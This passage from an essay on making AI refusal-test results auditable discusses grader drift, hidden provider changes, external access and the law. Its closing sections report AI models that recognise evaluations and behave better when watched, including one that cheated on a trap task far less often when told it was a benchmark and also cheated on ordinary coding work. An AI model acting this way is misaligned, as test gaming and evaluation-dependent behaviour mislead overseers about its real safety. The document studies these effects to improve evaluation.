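- public: on a public set of prompts, training raised refusals from 71% to 94%
- restricted: 90 days of monitoring revealed no worsening pattern of incidents

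The imaginary panel accepts the threshold claim within its stated scope but adds three caveats. The grader disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200, and the authors hadn't allowed for this in their calculation. They tested the model without the software that would let it work as an agent. They also didn't check whether it behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

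These are serious caveats. At an 8% disagreement rate, the grader would differ from people on about 190 of the 2,400 answers. That matters if the model came close to the threshold, and in that case "adequately supported" seems too generous. The example also shows an advantage of controlled review, because readers learn about all three weaknesses without seeing a dangerous prompt, whereas a developer's own summary might have mentioned none of them.

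### Objections to the tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that the most important evidence is too dangerous to share. They argue that only the public tier requires publication, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence. This seems right for most tests. Where it isn't, researchers can still publish, but they have to claim less.

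A more damaging objection is that AI companies don't need a conference. They can announce that a model is safe in a report on their own website, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did with the model reports that Reed and colleagues scored. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators treat reviewed findings differently. But the rule still wouldn't apply to model reports, which contain many of the claims that accompany a release. Stricter rules might also drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't satisfy even confidential reviewers, that tells readers something about the claim. But readers would learn this only if the company submitted the paper.

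Another objection is that reproducing a test proves little when the deployed system keeps changing and faces attackers the test didn't include. The reply is that a statement of scope makes this uncertainty traceable, much as Guba replaced stable results with trackable variance. But an author can disclose that the tested version may differ from the deployed one without knowing by how much.

Finally, the reviewers might leak material or become too close to the companies. The proposal would exclude academics who had received money from a leading AI company in the past two years. Reviewers would also step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. They would read the material in a secure environment that logs their access, and they could not keep copies. Few people are qualified, so these rules may be hard to follow.

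### Confidential reviewers and qualitative auditors

Controlled review resembles a qualitative audit. Miller listened to interview tapes that the readers of a dissertation would not normally hear, and the auditor of the diabetes study read raw data from patients. In both cases, readers had to rely on someone who had seen more than they could. The NeurIPS panel would likewise read the private material and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words.

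The effort is comparable too. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours per paper, divided among five to seven people, or about six to 12 hours each. Miller, working alone, spent 13 to 18 hours on each dissertation. Several readers can catch each other's mistakes, which nobody could do for Miller. But the panel would start with at most five papers a year, so most safety claims would not be reviewed this way.

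Miller had taught most of the students, whereas the panel members aren't supposed to know whose paper they are reviewing. They may soon work it out, though. In the invented example, the private material includes access to the model itself, and an expert who spends an hour with a leading commercial model can probably guess who made it.

A larger difference is who decides what the reviewer sees. A doctoral student has the tapes, transcripts and notes, and withholds some of them from readers mainly to protect the people interviewed. An AI company withholds material partly for safety and partly to protect its business, and may benefit if a weakness stays hidden. Confidential reviewers who see only what the company has prepared can check the claims against that material, but can't easily tell whether anything is missing.

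### What a reviewer would need to see

In January 2026, two groups set out what access outsiders need to test claims about the most capable models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. Much of its framework for testing dangerous abilities would also help someone reviewing a refusal test.

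At the lowest level, evaluators get the system prompt, versions of the model without safety training, and the ability to switch filters on and off. This access would solve much of the credit assignment problem. If a model refused 470 of 500 requests with its filters on and 400 with them off, the reviewer could attribute 70 refusals to the filters. The middle level adds the sampling settings, log-probabilities and the filters' responses to individual requests. At the highest level, evaluators can also inspect the model's internal workings, the filters' thresholds and full transcripts of the company's own tests.

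Charnock and colleagues give versioning less attention. They write that independent replication requires stable access, meaning continued access to a model after newer ones replace it, but none of their three levels includes this or a history of changes to the deployed system. They also warn that a company may change a model considerably while outsiders are testing it before release, so the outsiders may describe a version that the public never uses.

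In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues deal with this more directly. They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | How the auditor would deal with changes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly relies on the company's statements |
| Moderate | Months | Uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model matches the deployed one |
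| High | Several years | Monitors the model continuously, and certificates lapse when something important changes |
| Very high | Continuous | Also uses hardware attestation and records that reveal tampering |

Under this plan, each certificate would specify the model version, its safety configuration, how people access it, and which changes require a new review. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as an important change. Ristea and Mavroudis met the same difficulty when they tried to define a stable name.

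Lincoln and Guba told auditors to stop if the trail was incomplete, which would let a company escape an audit by withholding a file. Brundage and colleagues would instead have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This works only if the auditor knows the record exists.

Such access takes time and money. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators in 2025 had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is too short to design new tests or repeat many failed ones. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, at least $1 million for a moderate one, and several million dollars a year for more thorough ones. They thought only limited audits were achievable when they wrote. Few academic groups could pay for even a limited audit, so most would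 need funding from a public body or the company.

### What the law can compel

European law goes furthest. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams usually at least 20 business days, along with the system prompt and past test results where appropriate. The code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and it doesn't give every researcher who tests a model access to the records.

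California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws gives outsiders a dated log of changes to the served model. Feuerriegel and colleagues write that commercial developers have no obligation to disclose model changes publicly. That is broadly right for routine changes, although California requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Signatories of the European code also promise to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions for ten years. This documentation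 is the closest thing to a log, but it mainly covers the model and its training, and outsiders have no general right to read it. It might not include a new filter or default setting, and a fall in refusals from 94% to 89% would not in itself be a reportable incident.

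## An audit trail for one safety test, and the disclosures it still lacks

Without the provider's log of changes, an evaluator has to build an audit trail from records she can keep herself. Qualitative researchers who use language models to code interviews have worked out much of what those records should contain, and their advice applies almost directly to a grader.

### When a language model does the coding

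Boudourides (2026) says in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis* that an ordinary audit trail is no longer enough once a hosted model codes the data, because random variation, unannounced updates and retired models also affect the coding. Boudourides asks researchers to record the exact model version ("gpt-4-0613" rather than "GPT-4"), the prompts, the sampling settings and the date of access, and to archive the raw output alongside the human-corrected version.

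In a worked example, a model classifies the working relationships described in 200 interview excerpts, for instance as mentorship or rivalry. The researcher then checks a stratified random sample of 20% of the outputs, with some from each group, and records every correction in a separate log.

As rules of thumb, Boudourides also suggests revising the prompt if the chance-corrected agreement between the human and the model is below 0.70, and revising the coding scheme and recoding everything if the two disagree on more than 20% of the sample.

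These thresholds are only illustrative, as Boudourides says, and the second would be nearly useless for a refusal test. If a person labels 94% of the answers "refused", a broken grader that labels every answer "refused" disagrees with her on only 6%, well inside the limit. But two labellers with those rates would disagree on 6% by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 6/6, or zero. An evaluator should therefore rely on the first rule and include in the sample plenty of the rare answers that the grader didn't count as refusals.

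*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps most of these records automatically. It works in a spreadsheet, with one row for each piece of text and the model's output beside it. For each run, it saves the model, the prompt, the rows covered and the time. It sends each piece of text to the model separately, because if a researcher gives a chatbot all the interviews at once and asks for themes, nobody can easily tell which passages the chatbot used.

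Lu and colleagues use "process auditability" to mean how far someone can trace a conclusion back to the data, the instructions, the output for each item and the way the researchers combined those outputs. When they recoded a published interview study, its codebook named the categories without fully defining them, so they had to look for the definitions in the original researcher's dissertation. Readers of a safety report have the same problem if it gives the label "refused" but not the grader's instructions.

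In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026), four researchers coded a transcript by hand and then with a model's help. One noticed that the model picked out eight excerpts but then assigned codes to ten. A safety evaluator can catch the same kind of error by counting, since 1,000 answers should produce 1,000 labels. Ngo and colleagues recommend a codebook that users can lock, saved prompts and settings, and a checksum for the model.

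In all of these projects, if the provider retires the model, the researcher can code the same interview transcripts with another one. A safety evaluator can replace a grader in this way, but not the tested model, because the tested model produces the data.

### The template for a refusal test

Suppose that on 17 March a group sends 200 harmful prompts to a closed model identified by a dated snapshot name. It collects five answers to each prompt and reports that the model refused 94.0% of the time. The table applies Halpern's six classes of record to this test. Four classes have a second row for records that only the provider holds.

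| Class of record | Item to keep | Who holds it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The prompts, the exact text of every request, and all 1,000 answers with their times, settings and returned model name | Evaluator | Yes, though some of the text may need confidential review |
| Raw data | Hidden instructions, and whatever the model wrote before a filter stopped or replaced it | Provider | No |
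| Data reduction and analysis products | The grader's version and full instructions, its 1,000 labels, and 200 labels by a person | Evaluator | Yes, by regrading the answers |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | The code that turns the labels into 94.0%, the margin, and the exact wording of the claim | Evaluator | Yes, by recalculating |
| Process notes | A dated log of decisions, failed calls and retries | Evaluator | Partly, by comparing the log with the saved files |
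| Process notes | A dated log of changes to the weights, filters, default settings and routing | Provider | No |
| Intentions and dispositions | The plan, the result the group expected, and who paid for the test | Evaluator | Partly, if the group filed the plan elsewhere before the first run |
| Intentions and dispositions | Any special treatment of accounts that the provider recognises as testers' | Provider | Only roughly, by also testing from an ordinary account |
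| Instrument development information | Pilot runs, discarded prompts and earlier grader instructions | Evaluator | Partly, because an outsider can't tell whether some are missing |
| Instrument development information | Whether the developer trained the model on the test's prompts | Provider | Only roughly, by writing new prompts |

The provider's records fit this scheme less well than the evaluator's, because Halpern's classes assume that the researcher holds the whole trail.

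The grader counted 940 answers as refusals and 60 as something else. The person could label all 60 and a random 140 of the 940, which would make the 200 human labels more useful than a purely random sample. If three of those 140 contain usable help, about 20 of the 940 probably do, and the true refusal rate may be two percentage points lower. Boudourides warns that language models favour the most common reading of a text and recommends reading outliers deliberately. In a refusal test, an outlier might be an apology followed by working instructions.

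The earlier cases are incomplete in different rows of this table. Many of the software-engineering articles didn't provide the raw data, Sarkar's process notes had too little about failed calls, and Latif's team didn't publish the text that outsiders would need to regrade its largest test. Developers who write model reports are unusual in having the information for both the provider's and the evaluator's rows, and they can choose which to publish.

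### Dividing a six-point fall

In June, a reader sends the same 200 prompts to the same model name, again five times each, and gets a refusal rate of 88.0%. The provider has since retired the hosted model that the group used as its grader, so she uses a newer one. She then runs the newer grader on the answers the group saved in March.

| Answers | Grader | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | March's | 94.0% |
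| March | June's | 91.5% |
| June | June's | 88.0% |

The first two figures describe the same text, so the 2.5 points between them come from the grader. The grader can't explain the remaining 3.5 points, because it was the same for the last two figures.

The 2.5-point difference is a net figure. June's grader might have changed 35 answers from "refused" to "not refused" and ten the other way. A reader can check those 45 answers in an afternoon and decide which grader was right. If most of the 35 open with a warning and then give usable instructions, March's figure was too high and 91.5% is the better estimate.

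She can't find out whether the two graders differ by the same amount on June's answers, because March's grader is no longer available. If it had scored those answers at 91.0%, the graders would differ by 3.0 points on them, and the model's refusals would have fallen by 3.0 points instead of 3.5. She could have run this check with an open-weight grader.

To judge whether the 3.5 points could be chance, she needs to know how much scores vary between runs. The group ran the whole test ten times in the week before its main run, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard-error formula gives at most 0.75 points for 1,000 independent answers, so it was worth measuring the spread instead of calculating it. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 × 1.0, or about 1.4 points.

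The gap of 3.5 points is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in 30, a figure that allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten runs. A real change is the more likely explanation.

The change could still be on the reader's own side. An update to the software library that sends the requests might have altered a setting without her noticing, so she should compare her saved requests with the group's, character by character. If they match, the cause is probably in the provider's service. But the service has at least four parts that could have changed, and she has only one number:

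effect of new weights + hidden instructions + filters + serving changes = −3.5 points

A stricter filter might have added two points while new weights took away 5.5. Nothing in the trail rules this out.

The saved answers offer some hints. The fall of 3.5 points amounts to 35 answers. If these come from seven prompts that the model always refused in March and never refused in June, the provider may have relaxed a rule about one topic. If they are scattered over 35 prompts, a change in the sampling or the weights seems more likely. But retraining could produce either pattern, so she can't use these hints to work out how to divide the 3.5 points.

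In Guba's terms, the reader can use the saved records to track 2.5 of the six points to their source. She can say only that the other 3.5 probably arose somewhere in the provider's service.

If the provider had kept the March versions of each part, it could restore them one at a time and rerun the test. Even then, the share of the change attributed to each part might depend on the order in which they were restored. A filter can block only what the model would otherwise have answered, so it has a larger effect when the model is less cautious.

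### What evaluators hold but often leave out

Evaluators could fill some of the gaps in published trails without asking anyone. One model for this is *Transparent qualitative model-building in high-stakes digital governance*, a protocol for interview and document studies. The protocol calls for a version-control log of changes to the instruments, code definitions, inclusion decisions, redaction rules and reporting choices. A safety test also needs entries for what happened to each call. For the invented test, the five items that evaluators most often leave out might look like this:

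| Item | Entry in the log | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded prompts | 3 March: dropped 60 of 260 prompts because two people disagreed about whether they were harmful | That the group wrote only 200 prompts |
| Failed calls | 17 March: 23 requests timed out | That every request produced an answer the first time |
| Retries | 17 March: resent the 23 once, and all succeeded. Did not resend requests that a filter blocked, which count as refusals | That the score covers only text written by the model |
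| Grader revisions | 12 March: an answer with a warning and usable instructions now counts as complied. Regraded all pilot answers | That the pilot and the main run always used the same rule |
| Reasons for decisions | 9 March: raised the length limit from 500 to 2,000 tokens because 31 pilot answers stopped mid-sentence | That the group picked the limit for the score it gave |

The group had a sensible reason to drop the 60 prompts that might not be harmful, but that choice could matter more than anything else in this log. If the model had refused those prompts only 70% of the time in the pilot, the refusal rate across all 260 prompts would have been about 88.5% instead of 94.0%. That difference is nearly as large as the one between March and June. Both figures would be correct for the requests they cover, and a reader who knows about the 60 prompts can decide which set is closer to what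 she cares about.

The retry rule can also change the score. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of the 1,000 requests and the service returns an error each time. If the evaluator's program treats these errors as failed calls, it may resend the requests until some text comes back. All 20 could end up as usable answers, which would lower the refusal rate by two percentage points.

Reasons are the hardest of the five to reconstruct later. A program can save failed calls and old grader instructions automatically, but someone has to write down why the group raised the length limit. A sentence or two written the day of the change is probably enough.

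### What only the provider holds

The provider holds the other missing records. Without each one, an evaluator can't fully support a particular inference, although they can sometimes partly support it with other evidence.

| Missing record | Inference that its absence blocks | What an evaluator can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | That new weights, or any other particular change, caused the fall between March and June | Rerun a few of the prompts every week, to narrow down the date |
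| Hidden system prompt | That the refusals come from the model's training and would survive under another customer's instructions | Test with several system prompts of her own |
| Filters | That the model itself would refuse once an attacker got past the filter | Log errors and stock refusals separately |
| Routing | That all 1,000 answers came from the same system | Save the time and any identifier that comes with each answer |
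| Undisclosed defaults | That a difference between two models comes from the models and not from how the services sample | Set every value that the API accepts |
| Overlap between training and test data | That the model would refuse equally often on requests it has never encountered | Write new prompts and compare the rates |
| Special treatment of test accounts | That the public gets the system that the evaluator tested | Repeat part of the test from an ordinary account |

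Routing can change a score even if nobody changes a model. Suppose requests to one model name go to two configurations, one of which refuses 95% of the prompts and the other 81%. If three-quarters of the requests reach the first, the overall refusal rate is 91.5%. If the provider later sends only half of them there, the rate falls to 88.0%. This would account for all of the unexplained 3.5 points, although neither configuration would have changed. The overall rate also doesn't describe either of the two configurations that users reach.

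Undisclosed defaults go beyond the settings an evaluator can send. Michaelov and colleagues note that services generally don't reveal their decoding strategy, the whole procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, of which temperature is only one part. They therefore think it may be unwarranted even to assume that a service uses a publicly known procedure. Hidden system prompts are also common in chat products, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few products whose provider publishes any part of the prompt.

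Running the test can itself cause overlap between its prompts and a later model's training data. Michaelov and colleagues include cases where a developer trains on user data that happens to contain test questions. When the group running the safety test sent its 200 prompts in March, it gave the provider a copy. If the provider's terms allow training on such data, a later model might refuse those prompts more reliably without becoming more cautious in general.

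New prompts help to detect this, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. An evaluator can reduce any difference in difficulty by writing 400 prompts at the start, choosing 200 at random for the first test and keeping the rest unused. If the model refuses 94% of the first set a year later but only 85% of the second, overlap becomes a plausible explanation.

Account treatment is the hardest item for outsiders to verify. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider may serve different configurations to different users under the same name, through gradual rollouts, experiments, regional versions or account-specific rules. A provider can do this without intending to mislead anyone. Readers can allow for a difference they know about, such as the disabled cyber safeguards in UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, which Anthropic also disclosed. But if a provider applied a looser or stricter filter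 to a university's account without disclosing it, the university would report its results as if they held for everyone.

Testing from a second, ordinary account would reveal a large difference, though the provider may recognise the prompts from the first test. An evaluator would also have to check that the provider's terms allow it.

### Where the comparison with interviewers fails

A qualitative audit trail relies heavily on what researchers can observe about themselves. Rodgers and Cowles (1993) include notes on the researcher's self-awareness, context, methodological decisions and analysis among the records that support a trail. In an EdTech Books textbook chapter, the dependability audit is also a review of the researcher's own activities.

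An interviewer who starts asking gentler questions after a participant breaks down in tears can record the change that evening. An evaluator can also record changes to her prompts and grader, but even a perfect log of her work could contain nothing about what happened to the service between March and June.

Interviewers also change in ways they don't notice, and participants change for reasons they never mention, but an interviewer can often go back and ask a participant why an answer changed. If an evaluator asks the model in June why it now answers a request it refused in March, she only gets another output from the June service. The model normally has no record of its March answer and no reliable information about what the provider has changed since.

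Financial auditors, from whom Guba borrowed the idea of an audit trail, check records held by others by, for example, writing to a bank to confirm a company's balance. A model provider could similarly tell evaluators whether the weights, hidden instructions, filters, default settings and serving software behind a model name changed between two dates, answering yes or no for each. This would reveal no prompts or filter rules, although learning that a filter had changed might encourage some people to probe it.

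If the provider confirmed that only the filters had changed, the reader could attribute the 3.5 points to them, apart from any share due to chance. If it reported three changes, she could at least rule out other causes. The provider would probably have to list the serving software as changed nearly every time, judging by how often OpenAI's fingerprints changed. She would also have to trust the provider's answers, and a provider has more reason to slant them than a bank does.

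### A dependable test can still measure the wrong thing

Lu and colleagues distinguish how a result was produced from whether it is correct. In their interview study, for example, a model coded 23 transcripts twice for three topics, and the two passes agreed perfectly on which transcripts mentioned each topic. But the model counted 43 or 44 mentions of ethics review boards, while the original study had counted 33 in a larger set of interviews. For consent procedures, it counted 40 or 41, compared with 28 in the original. The model might have found mentions that the human coder missed, or it might have overcounted. The tool saves a quotation with every count, so someone can read the extra passages to find out.

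They also warn that a researcher can produce a complete trail without reading the model's reasons or the passages it quoted. An evaluator might therefore also record in the log which answers a person has read.

The model may also recognise that it is in a safety test and behave differently because of it, which checking labels will not reveal. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

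A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But suppose the model in the invented test recognises 90% of the conversations as a test, and refuses 97% of the time in those and 67% in the rest. The measured refusal rate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 67%, or 94%. A rerun would give about 94% again, the grader could be flawless, and an auditor could trace every figure to a saved answer. Yet if dangerous requests from ordinary users don't look like a test, the model would refuse only about two-thirds of them. A list of 200 blunt requests for dangerous help, each sent five times from one account, is fairly easy to recognise as a test.

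Some evidence suggests that recognition can matter this much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an informal experiment on a task that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The figures come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task that hadn't been built as a trap, although it had cheated in only about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tasks that had been.

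An evaluator can borrow this method for a refusal test by sending each prompt with and without such a line. If the refusal rate rises when the line is included, the original 94% probably overstates the model's caution elsewhere. If the rate stays the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without the extra line. More realistic prompts, embedded in conversations like those of real users, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

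Developers are better placed to investigate this because they can examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, the score for test awareness reached the level at which it is supposed to have shaped a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore know that it may have affected a large share of the audits, but not how much to adjust the results.
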